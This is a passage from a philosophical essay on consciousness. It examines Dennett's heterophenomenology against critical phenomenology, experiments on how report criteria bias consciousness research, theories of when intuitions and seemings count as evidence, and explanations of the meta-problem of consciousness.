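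Goldman also used blindsight to argue that seeing is more than believing. If someone told a patient what was in his blind area, the patient would have beliefs about the objects there but would still say that he couldn't see them. Dennett can accept this, because he is interested in beliefs about experience. The patient believes that there is a cup on the table and that he does not see it, and both beliefs go into the catalogue.

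Dennett replied that researchers do not take blindsight patients at their word, but check for brain damage and rule out pretence and hysterical blindness. Goldman then asked whether researchers give the reports any initial credence. Dennett answered that of course they do, or they would not bother to investigate. Goldman thought this conceded the point, since people also check their eyesight and memory against other evidence, and nobody would call them agnostic about either. Dennett compared the researcher to an anthropologist who writes down what local people say about healing plants and postpones finding out whether the plants work.

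Goldman's description fits blindsight research better. An anthropologist can record that a plant is supposed to cure fevers without thinking it likely, but a researcher who describes blindsight as vision without experience has accepted the patients' reports that they have none. A strictly neutral researcher could say only that patients respond to things they believe they do not see. That would still be a remarkable discovery, and it might be the safer description, since Kim and Chong suspect that the patients have a weak experience.

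### Critical phenomenology

Velmans proposed an alternative that he called critical phenomenology. Researchers who follow it accept that people really have experiences and treat what they say as useful but fallible evidence of what those experiences are like. They can use brain recordings to correct reports, and reports to interpret brain recordings. Chalmers took up the idea as a middle position between neutrality and uncritical belief. On his version, a report is a guide to a person's experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt it.

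Velmans thought pain research was especially hard to describe in Dennett's terms. Between 1966 and 1998, the medical database Medline listed more than 148,000 publications on pain and its relief. Researchers measured pain by asking people to rate it or fill in questionnaires, and as late as 2005 they had no valid physiological measure. Velmans asked why anyone would spend so much effort removing a false belief, and how aspirin could do it.

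The question about aspirin has an easy answer. If a state of the nervous system makes people believe they are in pain, a drug that changes the state can also change the belief. Velmans's other question is better, because patients ask their doctors to stop the pain, and few would be satisfied if the doctor changed only their opinion about it. But Dennett doesn't say that pain is just an opinion. In an email exchange that Velmans (2001) published, Dennett protested that he didn't doubt the reality of experience and was neutral about its nature. He compared himself to someone who accepts that tuberculosis is real but denies that evil spirits cause it.

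Velmans replied that comparing qualia to evil spirits is not neutral. Dennett could fairly answer that a researcher may collect data neutrally while holding a theory about what they will show. But he also claimed that the catalogue of beliefs, together with the facts about brains and surroundings, "leaves out no objective phenomena and no subjective phenomena of consciousness". This claim is not neutral, because it implies that there is nothing more to a pain than beliefs about it and facts about the brain and surroundings. A researcher who is neutral about the nature of experience cannot assume this in advance. Scientists can follow Dennett's procedure without accepting his claim that it is complete.

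### Can an experiment tell the methods apart?

Dennett challenged his critics to name a respectable experiment that critical phenomenology permits and heterophenomenology forbids. Velmans in return asked Dennett for an experiment that breaks the rules of critical phenomenology, and reports that Dennett could not name one either.

Dennett and Velmans disagree about experiments that researchers perform on themselves. Dennett forbids what he calls "lone-wolf autophenomenology", in which the experimenter is the only subject. He encourages scientists to try out their own equipment but doesn't count the results as science until they have repeated the test on other people. Velmans finds this arbitrary. Someone designing an experiment on visual masking, in which a second image stops people from noticing the first, will start by checking that the mask works on their own eyes. This check is an observation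 like any other, but there is an ordinary reason to distrust it. It comes from one person who knows what is supposed to happen. Critical phenomenologists can share this worry, so they don't need to defend lone-wolf studies as sufficient evidence.

Chalmers agreed that both methods allow the same experiments. He said that whenever he describes a report as a guide to someone's experience, Dennett can describe it as one more fact about behaviour. The two men differ in how they interpret the results, and Chalmers thought that most scientists in the field interpret reports as he does. He cited their debates about how to tell whether someone has consciously perceived something, which he thought would have little content on Dennett's view.

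Dennett answered with the example of masked priming. Researchers flash a word on a screen and follow it immediately with a mask. People say they saw no word, but when asked to complete a word beginning with "fri", those shown "cold" are more likely to write "frigid", and those shown "scared" are more likely to write "fright". They may have been conscious of the word and forgotten it at once, or they may have taken it in without being conscious of it. They cannot tell which by introspection, so Dennett leaves the question open at the start.

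Dennett did not think the question of whether people had been conscious of a masked word and then forgotten it had to stay open. Suppose they responded to some feature of the word that, in every other situation, only someone conscious of it could detect. That would be a fairly good reason to say that this had happened, and they would learn it about themselves from the theory. The debate has content on this account, so Chalmers's description of Dennett's view was unfair.

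But to build such a theory, scientists must first decide which of the other cases were conscious. Dennett says they should start from everyday assumptions about what people are and are not conscious of, and revise these as the theory improves. Those assumptions come largely from what people say about themselves, so a scientist who starts from them is already giving reports some initial trust, as Chalmers and Velmans recommend. Dennett and Chalmers still disagree about what a successful theory would have explained. Chalmers thinks no account of behaviour and brain activity could be enough to explain experience, and he says the question of whether one could be enough comes before any question about experiments.

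### What researchers do now

Many current studies sort their results by what people report. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness* (2025), Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues describe a common approach in which researchers show people the same faint image many times and compare brain activity when people say they saw it with activity when they say they did not. Other researchers prefer objective measures, such as whether people can identify the image better than chance. But people often do better than chance with images they say are invisible, and some studies have found that people report different experiences even when they perform equally well.

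Sorting by report can distort the results, because people differ in how sure they need to be before they say "seen". Suppose four images produce brain signals with strengths of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Someone who says "seen" to anything above 3 will have an average of 2 for the unseen images and 6 for the seen ones. If that person becomes more cautious and says "seen" only above 5, the averages rise to 3 and 7. The brain's response to each image has not changed, but both "unconscious" and "conscious" processing now look stronger.

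Fahrenfort and colleagues tested this by recording electrical activity from people's scalps while they watched a rapid series of striped textures, one of which sometimes contained a square. In some blocks, people heard an unpleasant tone and lost a little money if they missed a square, which encouraged them to say "seen". In others, they were penalised for reporting a square that wasn't there. In the second experiment, people answered on the Perceptual Awareness Scale, a four-point scale like the one researchers have given to blindsight patients.

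| Experiment | People | Reluctance to say "seen" (*c*), misses penalised / false alarms penalised | Ability to tell squares from no squares (*d'*), misses penalised / false alarms penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no response | 16 | −0.30 / 0.73 | 2.12 / 2.39 |
| Perceptual Awareness Scale | 26 | −0.59 / 0.60 | 1.29 / 1.59 |

The penalties greatly changed how willing people were to report a square but had much less effect on how well they could detect one. The researchers then used a computer program to classify the recordings by whether a square had appeared. When they sorted the trials by report, the program did better on those from the cautious blocks, as the arithmetic predicts. Without the sorting, this advantage disappeared. The four-point scale did not prevent the problem, although the researchers instructed people to answer according to what they experienced.

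In *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness'* (2025), Sandberg and Overgaard reply that hardly anyone treats such reports as flawless. They cite a paper in which 32 researchers advise against relying on reports alone to show that processing is unconscious. They also object that punishment would distort almost any psychological test. Participants were told to choose the lowest rating only when "100% convinced" that there was no square, and Sandberg and Overgaard argue that this instruction concerns confidence rather than experience. In their *Response to comment* (2025), Fahrenfort and colleagues answer that people's criteria also shift without punishment, for example when squares become more common, and that admitting the problem does not remove it. They add that most of the consciousness researchers surveyed for *An academic survey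 on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (2022) rated subjective measures as the best way to check whether someone has consciously perceived something.

Both sides of this exchange treat reports as fallible evidence of experience, much as critical phenomenology recommends. Fahrenfort and colleagues mainly object that two identical experiences can lead to different reports. They note that about two thirds of a large group of consciousness researchers thought that rewards and penalties can shift people's reports without changing what they perceive. This supports Chalmers's view of how scientists interpret reports. Dennett could still redescribe these results by saying that the penalties changed people's answers without changing their beliefs about what they had seen.

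Some researchers try to do without reports. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025) reviews studies that record from inside the human skull, and explains that brain activity involved in preparing a report can look like activity responsible for the experience. In one kind of study, people just watch, and researchers infer what they perceive from their involuntary eye movements. If brain activity appears only when people have to report, the researchers attribute it to what happens after perception.

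These studies are hard to describe as studies of belief, because their purpose is to find the activity that reflects an experience whether or not the person reports it. Yet Dennett's rules allow them, since he counts facts about the body and brain as data. Researchers also needed earlier evidence of what people perceive when they make certain eye movements to know what those movements indicate, and at least some of that evidence has to come from asking people. A heterophenomenologist can therefore treat the eye movements as a sign of what people would have said if asked.

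## When a seeming is evidence

A psychologist can record that someone seemed to see no word on the screen and treat this as a fact to explain. Philosophers who argue from Mary's story, or from a toothache, have to get from how things seem to how things are. Some have proposed general rules for when that step is legitimate. Others think philosophers should not take it, or never actually do.

### Trusting appearances by default

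In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007), Michael Huemer defends the most permissive rule, which he calls phenomenal conservatism. Under this rule, if it seems to someone that p, they have at least some justification for believing p, unless they also have a defeater, which is a reason that takes the justification away. The rule treats every kind of seeming alike. Huemer's examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* are seeing a squirrel outside the window, remembering a tomatillo cake, feeling slightly thirsty, and finding it obvious on reflection that nothing completely blue is also red.

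Huemer's best-known argument is that rejecting the rule is self-defeating. People base nearly all their serious beliefs on how things seem to them, and a belief is justified only if its basis can justify it. So if seemings justify nothing, nearly all serious beliefs are unjustified, including the belief that seemings justify nothing. Laurence BonJour objected that this proves only that some seemings justify beliefs. Huemer answers that anyone who trusts one kind of seeming and not another must point to a relevant difference, and he finds none between intuition, introspection and the senses. A critic could suggest that independent checking is such a difference, since people have often checked what they see against what they touch, but nobody has checked a judgement about Mary against anything comparable.

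Defeaters come in two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that p is false. For example, a stick in water looks bent but feels straight to the hand. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the seeming, whether or not p is true. If someone learns that red lamps are shining on a red-looking vase, they have no evidence that the vase is some other colour, but its look is now only weak evidence that it is red. If it seems to someone that Mary learns something, a valid deduction of what red is like from the physical facts would rebut that seeming. Evidence that they had pictured a Mary who merely knows a lot of science would undercut it, though Mary might still learn something. Nearly all the psychological findings in this debate are undercutting defeaters. Fischer and Sytsma's experiment gives people a reason to distrust a judgement they made while reading the word "zombie",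 but no direct reason to think that zombies are inconceivable.

The usual objection is that the rule is too generous. Peter Markie imagined someone who looks at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, has it seem to them that the tree was planted on 24 April 1914. Huemer accepts that this person would have some justification, but points out that any normal adult has a defeater, because they know that people can't date trees that way.

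Susanna Siegel's example is harder for Huemer. Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and the belief makes his face look angry to her. By Huemer's rule, Jack's angry look supports Jill's belief, as long as she doesn't know the belief caused it. Huemer accepts this too. A philosopher could be in Jill's position if an unexamined habit of thinking of minds as separate from bodies made it seem obvious that a physical duplicate could lack experience. The rule would entitle that philosopher to start from the intuition, but not to keep relying on it after learning where it came from. It would also give no support to a colleague who doesn't share the intuition.

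Huemer also needs seemings to be different from beliefs. Richard Foley described someone who believes a claim on evidence that falls just short of justifying it. If merely believing a claim added justification, that addition would be enough to make the belief justified. Huemer avoids this absurd result by treating a seeming as an experience that inclines a person to believe something. If Dennett is right that seeming is only a kind of judging, Huemer loses that defence.

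### Bealer on why intuitions count

George Bealer did not trust all seemings equally. In *A Theory of the A Priori* (1999), he describes the intuitions that matter in philosophy as intellectual seemings that present their content as necessary. For example, it seems that a claim must be true if its denial is false. It also seems that a house will fall if someone digs away its foundations, but not that it *must* fall, since it could have stayed up under other laws of nature.

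Bealer argued first against followers of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who accept three principles:

1. A person's evidence consists only of their experiences and observations.
2. A theory is justified for a person if and only if it belongs to the simplest overall theory that explains all or most of that evidence.
3. The natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need, are that simplest theory.

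These principles use words such as "justified" and "evidence", which don't belong to the basic vocabulary of physics or chemistry. Quineans also hold that the simplest statement of the sciences contains no definitions of these words. So the principles are not part of the natural sciences, and by their own standard they are unjustified. Bealer kept the second and third principles and changed the first, so that a person's basic evidence includes intuitions as well as experiences.

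If the argument works, anyone who wants a theory of justification needs some intuitions about justification. It doesn't follow that anyone's intuitions about physical duplicates are any good, so Bealer also had to explain what makes an intuition evidence. He argued that intuitions must have a necessary link with the truth, and that a reliable one is not enough. He imagined a creature who guesses difficult mathematical truths correctly because far more intelligent beings put the guesses into its head by telepathy. The guesses are reliable, but the creature has no reason to believe them. On Bealer's account of the necessary link, someone in good enough cognitive conditions who worked their intuitions into a theory would necessarily end up with a theory that is right about whether most of those intuitions are true. He thought this follows from what it is to understand a concept, because a person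 whose intuitions about a concept were mostly wrong would not fully understand it.

*Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, a 2010 paper, argues that Bealer's account of what it is to possess a concept has serious problems and that, even if it is correct, it does not follow that people can answer the central questions of philosophy by reflecting on their intuitions. Bealer admits that human beings may not be in the ideal conditions he describes, and says that they come close only for "suitably elementary propositions". Dennett disputes that Mary's story involves such a proposition, since he thinks nobody can imagine someone who knows every physical fact. Bealer's theory may well protect the intuition that a lucky guess is not knowledge, but it would protect the intuition about Mary only if that intuition were shown to concern an elementary proposition.

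### The judgement or the fact

Huemer and Bealer both start from a mental state. Timothy Williamson objects that this gets philosophical evidence wrong. Philosophers arguing from an imagined case usually write that Mary learns something, and seldom that they find it intuitive that she does. In Williamson's view, the fact about the case is the evidence. He thinks philosophers who retreat to facts about their own minds make their task needlessly hard, because they then have to show how a state of their minds bears on knowledge, morality or anything else outside them.

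Joshua Earlenbaugh and Bernard Molyneux raise the same difficulty in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*. They find it hard to see how looking into one's own mind could supply evidence about abstract or merely possible things. The difficulty is smaller for some claims about consciousness, because their subject matter is in the mind. But it applies fully to the claim that consciousness could have been absent from a physically identical world.

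Williamson also doubts that there are intellectual seemings of the kind Bealer describes. When he considers a well-known case, he finds in himself only a conscious inclination to believe the verdict.

His proposal runs into trouble because people often disagree about the fact. If Jackson's evidence is that Mary learns something and Dennett thinks she need not, they can't settle the matter by appealing to the evidence, since they disagree about what it is. Jackson also needs some reason to count the verdict as a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) suggests a way to combine the two views. Having the intuition gives a person some initial justification for believing that Mary learns something, and the claim that she learns something is then evidence for or against physicalism. Someone can reject either step. Dennett distrusts the intuition, while Lewis and Loar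 accept the verdict but deny that it counts against physicalism.

Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch go further than Williamson and deny that philosophers rely on intuitions at all. They examined influential discussions of imagined cases and say that the philosophers in them support their verdicts with arguments. Nevin Climenhaga replies in *Intuitions are Used as Evidence in Philosophy* (2018) that three habits of philosophers are hard to explain on that view. Philosophers tend to believe what they find intuitive, they offer error theories (explanations of why a false claim seems true) for intuitions that conflict with their theories, and they reject a theory more confidently when it faces several counterexamples of different kinds.

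In a short essay for Oxford University Press, *Is it right to use intuition as evidence?* (2019), Climenhaga illustrates the second habit with a wartime doctor who secretly kills a soldier with toothache and uses his organs to save five others. Philosophers who think an act is right if it has the best results might say that this one only seems wrong because people confuse it with similar cases that would end badly. Climenhaga argues that nobody would try to explain the intuition away unless it would otherwise count against the theory. Some practices are easy to explain if intuitions serve as evidence, and Andow (2021) also treats these practices as a real difficulty for those who deny that intuitions play this role.

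Philosophers of mind do the same. Few functionalists claim to lack the intuition that the population of China, organised to work like a brain, would feel nothing. They try to explain it away or adjust their theory to fit it. Dennett admitted to feeling the zombic hunch and tried to account for it. Cappelen and Deutsch could reply that functionalists are explaining why intelligent colleagues *believe* something false, which would need explaining even if nobody treated intuitions as evidence. But Dennett did not believe the hunch, so in his own case he could only be explaining an inclination to believe it. Climenhaga has the better account of how these philosophers behave, though, as he says, they might still be wrong to behave that way.

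### Ordinary tests of reliability

In *Mind, Consciousness, and Free Will* (2018), Paul Thagard argues that thought experiments can suggest hypotheses but cannot justify conclusions. He cites findings that philosophical intuitions vary with ethnicity, gender, personality and age. When philosophers do agree, he thinks their common education explains the agreement better than a shared grasp of a concept does. He adds that agreement would do little to justify a conclusion, because scientists often make progress by giving up concepts everyone shares.

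According to Fehige and Stuart's *Introduction* (2014) to a journal issue on thought experiments, Thagard regards intuitions as neural reactions to a story. On his view, these reactions are sensitive to the real world only if the person has had the right kind of experience with the story's subject. Neonatal nurses can often tell at once that a baby has an infection, and experienced firefighters can often tell at once how a fire will spread. They have usually found out afterwards whether they were right, but nobody has had that kind of practice with physical duplicates.

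Edouard Machery gives a more detailed argument in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). Judgements about philosophical cases often differ between demographic groups, or change with slight rewording or with the order in which people read the cases. Machery infers that the judgements are unreliable and that philosophers should suspend judgement on the questions that depend on them. He grants that the effects are rarely large, but thinks they can add up.

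The LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) explains why Machery doesn't think this is an accident. Rival theories usually agree about everyday situations. To choose between them, philosophers need strange cases that separate features which normally go together, and people judge these cases badly. The zombie story fits this description, since it separates experience from everything that ordinarily accompanies it.

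The evidence that intuitions vary between groups has weakened since the first studies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several differences between cultures and between men and women did not replicate, and that Joshua Knobe argued in 2021 that intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups and across ways of presenting a case. Dixon (2024), in *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, argues that Machery's argument from unreliability fails. A small difference between groups also does not, alone, show whether most people's intuitions are right. Suppose 80% of one group and 70% of another accept a verdict. Most people in both groups are then right if the verdict is true and wrong if it is false.

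Machery's argument therefore threatens the zombie story more than the Mary story. Gregory and colleagues found the usual judgement about Mary widespread in every group they compared, so Machery has little variation to use there. Fischer and Sytsma shifted people's answers moderately by changing one word in the zombie story, which is the kind of effect he has in mind.

Another objection is that nobody can calibrate intuitions the way an engineer checks a new instrument against one known to work. Robert Cummins called philosophical intuition "epistemologically valueless" for this reason, and Irikefe, in *The Calibration Critique of the Philosophical Method of Cases*, attributes similar criticisms to Jonathan Weinberg and Avner Baz, among others. The standard reply is that if every source of evidence needed an independent check, the source used for the check would need one too, and nobody would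 be justified in believing anything.

The demand therefore fails as a universal requirement, but a modest version still holds. People can compare sight with touch, and memory with a diary. These comparisons rely on the senses, but they could have revealed conflicts and mostly don't. Introspection has passed some tests of this kind and failed others, such as the playing card test. Judgements about whether zombies are possible have never undergone such a test, so it is reasonable to give them less weight, even without proof that they are wrong.

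### How much a seeming changes the odds

Probability gives a more exact way to ask what a seeming supports. Let S be the statement that something seems to be so. To find out how strongly S favours a hypothesis H over a rival, one divides the probability of S if H is true by the probability of S if the rival is true:

P(S given H) / P(S given the rival)

Multiplying the earlier odds on H by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is 1, S is no evidence either way.

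The red-looking vase shows how two kinds of defeater work. Suppose, for illustration, that the vase is equally likely to be red or white, and that in daylight a red vase looks red 98% of the time and a white one 2% of the time. The ratio is 49, so someone who sees it look red should be 98% confident that it is red. Red lamps would be an undercutting defeater. Under them a white vase would look red as often as a red one, so the ratio would fall to 1 and the confidence would return to 50%. A label on the base reading "white" would be a rebutting defeater, because it would add separate evidence that the vase is white while leaving the ratio for the vase's look at 49.

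Now suppose we start with even odds between phenomenal realism and strong illusionism. The evidence is that it seems to people that they have experiences, meaning only that they are inclined to judge so. Realists expect this, and so do illusionists, who hold that people are under exactly this illusion. If the probability of the evidence is 0.95 on realism and 0.90 on illusionism, the ratio is about 1.06, and the probability of realism rises from 50% to about 51%. The seeming is therefore very weak evidence for realism over illusionism, however vivid or widespread it is.

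The figure of 0.90 assumes that illusionists can explain why people would have the illusion. If they could not, and their theory gave the seeming a probability of only 0.10, the same seeming would raise the probability of realism to about 90%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how well each side explains the intuition.

Suppose instead that the evidence is "I am in pain", where "pain" means felt pain. If strong illusionism is true, nobody has ever felt anything in this sense, so the evidence has a probability of zero. As long as the evidence has some probability under realism, a single toothache refutes strong illusionism. Prior arguments for illusionism can't change this, however strong they are, because they only raise its prior odds, which the evidence then multiplies by zero.

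An illusionist can accept all of this arithmetic but deny that felt pain is part of anyone's evidence. On this view, people's evidence is their judgement that they are in pain, so the first calculation applies. The two sides could therefore agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about which proposition is the evidence.

Being nearly certain of the pain, rather than fully certain, doesn't work as a compromise either. If strong illusionism rules out felt pain, then anyone who is 99% sure of feeling pain can give illusionism at most a 1% chance. Likewise, a philosopher who gives illusionism a 20% chance can be at most 80% sure of ever having felt anything. Most people would find that a strange thing to say during a toothache, though an illusionist doesn't have to accept its strangeness as an argument.

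The same choice arises with Mary, but the stronger evidence helps the dualist less there. Dualism and most versions of physicalism both make it likely that people will have the intuition that Mary learns something. Even the fact that she learns something would not refute physicalism, since Lewis and Loar can both accept it. For the evidence to have zero probability on physicalism, it would have to be that she learns a truth the physical facts leave open. That is the conclusion of the knowledge argument, so nobody can claim it as evidence just by considering the case.

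### Why pain might be different from Mary

Thagard rejects intuitions about cases, but he says that people have experiences when they think, perceive or feel pain. He thinks we would have to give up materialism if science could not explain these experiences. His positions are consistent because there are reasons to trust introspective judgements that don't apply to verdicts about imagined scientists.

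One reason is the idea that in experience, appearance and reality coincide. A straight stick can look bent, but if something feels painful, there seems to be no question of whether the pain is really there. Maung argues in *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* that an illusion concerns whether the content of an experience is accurate, and that it makes no sense to call the presence of the experience itself an illusion.

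This conflates two claims. The first is that whatever feels like pain is pain, which is hard to deny. The second is that whoever *judges* that they are in pain is in pain, which is much less obvious, because a person's judgement may not match their experience. Maung himself reports an example from Charles Siewert: if the light on a white box slowly turns red, a person may go on judging the box to be white while its appearance changes. An illusionist can accept the first claim and say that nothing has ever felt like pain. To rule that out, the realist needs the second claim or some other way to show that the feeling is there.

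Bertrand Russell said that people are acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, without inference. Acquaintance requires its object to exist. Someone who hallucinates a pink rat has an appearance of a rat but is not acquainted with one, because there is no rat. Likewise, nobody could be acquainted with a pain that wasn't there. According to Richard Fumerton, a person has a justified belief that does not rest on other beliefs when they are acquainted with a fact, with the thought of that fact, and with the match between the two.

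Brie Gertler explains how this might work without a causal signal from the pain to the belief. When someone thinks "that house looks old", the house causes the thought from a distance. But Gertler says that when they attend to a pain and think "it feels like *this*", the pain is part of the thought, so the thought could not have occurred without it. Chalmers uses a similar view to defend beliefs about consciousness against debunking arguments.

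Huemer has a good objection to BonJour, who held that every conscious state includes an infallible awareness of itself but allowed that people can still misdescribe their experience. Suppose someone has an experience with one feature, carelessly judges that it has another, and has no reason to suspect a mistake. BonJour says the belief is justified. But the person is directly aware only of the first feature, and it is hard to see how awareness of one feature could justify belief in a different one. Huemer concludes that the belief is justified because it seems true, and that correct introspective beliefs must be justified in the same way.

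That last step is questionable, because a mistaken belief might rest only on a seeming, while a correct one rests on both a seeming and the pain itself. Two people could then feel equally sure but have different evidence. A defender of acquaintance can consistently say this, but must admit that how sure people feel doesn't indicate which evidence they have. The philosophers in Santa Cruz who reported a special feel of thinking were presumably as confident as those who reported none. If people do have acquaintance, it could supply the stronger evidence in the probability example, but an illusionist who denies that there are felt pains will also deny that anyone is acquainted with one.

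### Does experience reveal its own nature?

Some philosophers make a stronger claim, known as revelation, that a person who has an experience and attends to it is in a position to know everything essential to it. If revelation is true, someone in pain can know what pain is, in addition to knowing by acquaintance that they are in pain. Philip Goff defends a version of this claim.

Physicalists have reason to resist revelation, because it leads to dualism. If revelation is true and pain is essentially a state of the nervous system, then a person in pain could know this just by attending to the pain. But people had headaches for thousands of years without learning that they had neurons. So if revelation is true, pain is not essentially a state of the nervous system. David Lewis thought that something like revelation is part of the ordinary understanding of experience, and concluded that a physicalist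 must reject that part.

Lewis could do so without denying that anyone feels pain, because people can know that a thing exists while knowing little about what it is. People drank water long before anyone knew about hydrogen. A defender of revelation will answer that water has a hidden nature because people know it through its effects on them, whereas no such effect comes between a pain and the person who feels it. But feeling a pain directly doesn't show that the feeling reveals the pain's nature. The listener in Dennett's guitar string example heard the overtone directly and still took the sound to be simple.

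The appeal to introspection is also weaker than it looks. A pain does not seem to be made of nerve activity, but that is different from its seeming *not* to be. The first is only the absence of a seeming, which a physicalist should expect if attending to a pain reveals how it feels but not how the body produces it. Defenders can retreat to partial revelation, the view that experience reveals part of its essence. This is easier to believe, but the hidden part might be physical. To rebuild the argument for dualism, they would have to show that nothing in the hidden part could be physical, and introspecting a toothache does not seem to show that.

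## Explaining the intuitions without assuming they are true

Many people find it hard to believe that a headache could be nothing more than neural activity. The meta-problem of consciousness is to explain why. Chalmers counts this among the "easy" problems, because saying "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is behaviour. If scientists can explain all human behaviour by finding the mechanisms behind it, they can explain this remark too.

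Chalmers asks for a topic-neutral explanation of why people find consciousness puzzling, one that does not mention consciousness or use a near-synonym such as "qualia", "awareness" or "subjectivity". He does not accept as a solution the answer that people find consciousness puzzling because it is puzzling and they have noticed. Anyone who gave that answer would have to explain consciousness to explain the puzzlement, and illusionists could not accept it. He also rewords the intuitions in more neutral terms. "Pain is hard to explain physically" becomes something like "we have special properties that are hard to explain physically", a judgement that even a zombie might make.

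A topic-neutral explanation of why people say they are conscious can be correct even if consciousness helps cause them to say it. A psychologist can explain how someone adds two numbers by listing the steps, without mentioning the neurons that carry them out. Chalmers thinks consciousness might likewise carry out the steps that lead people to say they are conscious.

### A mechanism hidden from its owner

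Thomas Hobbes complained in 1655 that certain metaphysicians conclude that thinking needs no body merely because one can consider thinking without considering a body. Many modern proposals start from a similar idea:

1. A brain needs to keep track of its own states, for instance whether it is registering something red.
2. Introspection gives people the results of this tracking but not the machinery that produces them.
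3. So when people attend to their experiences, nothing about the experiences seems physical.
4. People then take the experiences to be non-physical.

In 1968 David Armstrong compared the last step to a stage trick in which a sheet hides a woman's head. The audience merely fails to see her head, but seems to see a woman without one.

Chalmers objects that people seldom conclude that something is absent just because they can't perceive it. A person whose head is hidden behind someone else in a crowd doesn't look headless. People who don't know how a computer runs its programs aren't tempted to think that the programs are non-physical. People can't observe the mechanisms behind their beliefs either, yet the belief that Paris is in France rarely seems mysterious in the way that pain does. The fact that these mechanisms are hidden may be part of the explanation, but something else has to account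 for the difference between pains and beliefs.

Chalmers uses the same comparison against philosophers who trace the puzzle to the fact that people's concepts of experience are independent of their physical concepts, since concepts of belief seem just as independent. Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, agrees that this independence never plausibly explained the intuitions, though he thinks physicalism can accommodate them better than Chalmers allows.

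A more promising idea, which Chalmers takes from Derk Pereboom and others, starts with how we see colour. The visual system has little information about the physics of surfaces, but it has to mark which objects are alike. It can do this efficiently by giving each object a position on red–green, blue–yellow and brightness scales. These scales are separate from those for shape and location, so colours seem to be simple qualities in addition to an object's other physical properties. The system works even if no object has such a quality. If introspection labels the brain's own sensory states in a similar way, they too will seem to have simple, non-physical qualities. Beliefs will not seem to have such qualities, because the brain can sort them by what they are about.

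Most people can accept that a tomato does not have the simple redness it appears to have, but very few can accept a similar claim about their pains. Chalmers credits François Kammerer with pointing out this difference. Chalmers suspects that the difference comes from a sense of acquaintance, the impression that experiences are directly present to us and that introspection reveals their full nature. He does not explain where this impression comes from, and he admits that his account is in some respects closer to a fuller description of the problem than to an explanation.

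### Shabasson's three hypotheses

In *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Shabasson (2021) tries to explain the sense of acquaintance. He is a strong illusionist, so he thinks a person looking at a ripe tomato is in a purely physical brain state and has no experience with a red feel. He uses three hypotheses to explain why the person is still disposed to report one.

- **Introspective opacity.** A process in the brain detects which sensory state the person is in and makes the answer available for report. The person gets the answer but cannot observe the process.
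- **The infallibility intuition.** People think they could be wrong about the tomato's colour but not about how it seems to them.
- **The justification constraint.** Anyone who judges something to be true also believes, at least tacitly, that they have some justification for it. That is why it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I have no reason to believe that it is."

Shabasson thinks the infallibility intuition comes from a difference in what people can check. Someone who doubts that a tomato is red can look again. If it now seems orange, they may decide they were wrong about its colour, but not that it never seemed red. To check whether it really seemed red, they would have to inspect the brain process that produced the judgement, which they can't do by introspection. A brain scan might reveal an error, but Shabasson suggests the intuition arises in a part of the mind that such knowledge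 does not reach. So people could learn that their judgements about how things seem are fallible and still feel that they are not.

Together, the hypotheses describe a person who is certain of a judgement and assumes that something justifies it, but cannot see what produced it. A felt quality directly present to the person would supply that justification. Shabasson argues that people unconsciously and mistakenly infer that their sensory states have such qualities, which then seem private, indescribable, simple and non-physical.

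This goes further than Armstrong's comparison, because it gives people a reason to add something to what they introspect. But the infallibility intuition is less general than the theory might suggest. Schwitzgebel's interviewees readily said that they had been wrong about how much of a desk looks clear. Shabasson can reply that he is concerned with simple judgements, such as which colour something seems to be, and he deliberately sets aside complicated ones about emotion. The comparison with beliefs is harder to answer. People are about as sure that they believe Paris is in France as that a tomato seems red to them, and they are no more aware of the process behind the first judgement than of the process behind the second. An explanation of the illusion has to show why they infer a felt quality for the tomato but not for the belief.

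Shabasson also assumes that the intuitions are widespread, perhaps universal. He says that people without training may not be aware of them until a thought experiment or an intuition pump brings them out. That may be true, but it makes the assumption hard to test, because people would say the same thing whether a story brought out a hidden intuition or created a new one.

### The wish to be understood

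In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) trace the puzzle to people's unusually strong drive to make their inner states understood. They argue that people invented gesture, art and language partly to satisfy this drive. But words carry far less information than the senses take in. They cite an estimate that the optic nerve carries about ten million bits per second, and they convert adults' reading speed for non-fiction, about 238 words a minute, to roughly 190 bits per second. They describe the gap as two orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of more than 50,000.

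When someone tries to tell a friend what a sunset looked like, the description leaves out most of the experience. On this account, people still want to be understood completely, find every description unsatisfying, and take what it leaves out as a sign that experience cannot be explained.

Fernando and colleagues offer this as an improvement on a proposal by Andy Clark and others, who see the brain as a machine for predicting its sensory input. On their view, the brain assigns great confidence to "red" or "pain" because hesitating over a predator's red beak would be dangerous. People later learn to question everything else about a situation while holding these judgments fixed, so they come to treat redness and pain as peculiar things that need their own explanation. Fernando and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why anyone would start talking about such things. They point out that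 chimpanzees can tell when they are uncertain but show no sign of inventing signals to convey what their inner states are like. They also describe Joseph, a deaf boy who had no language when the neurologist Oliver Sacks met him at age eleven, and who seemed to Sacks to yearn for one.

Joseph's case shows how badly a person can want to communicate, but it is not evidence about qualia. The loss of information may well explain why experiences seem impossible to put into words, but it explains other problem intuitions less well, such as that experiences are non-physical or hard to explain physically. Nobody can put every detail of a waterfall into words either, yet waterfalls do not seem non-physical. And a dull, steady ache, which has little detail to lose, seems as hard to explain physically as the experience of seeing a sunset.

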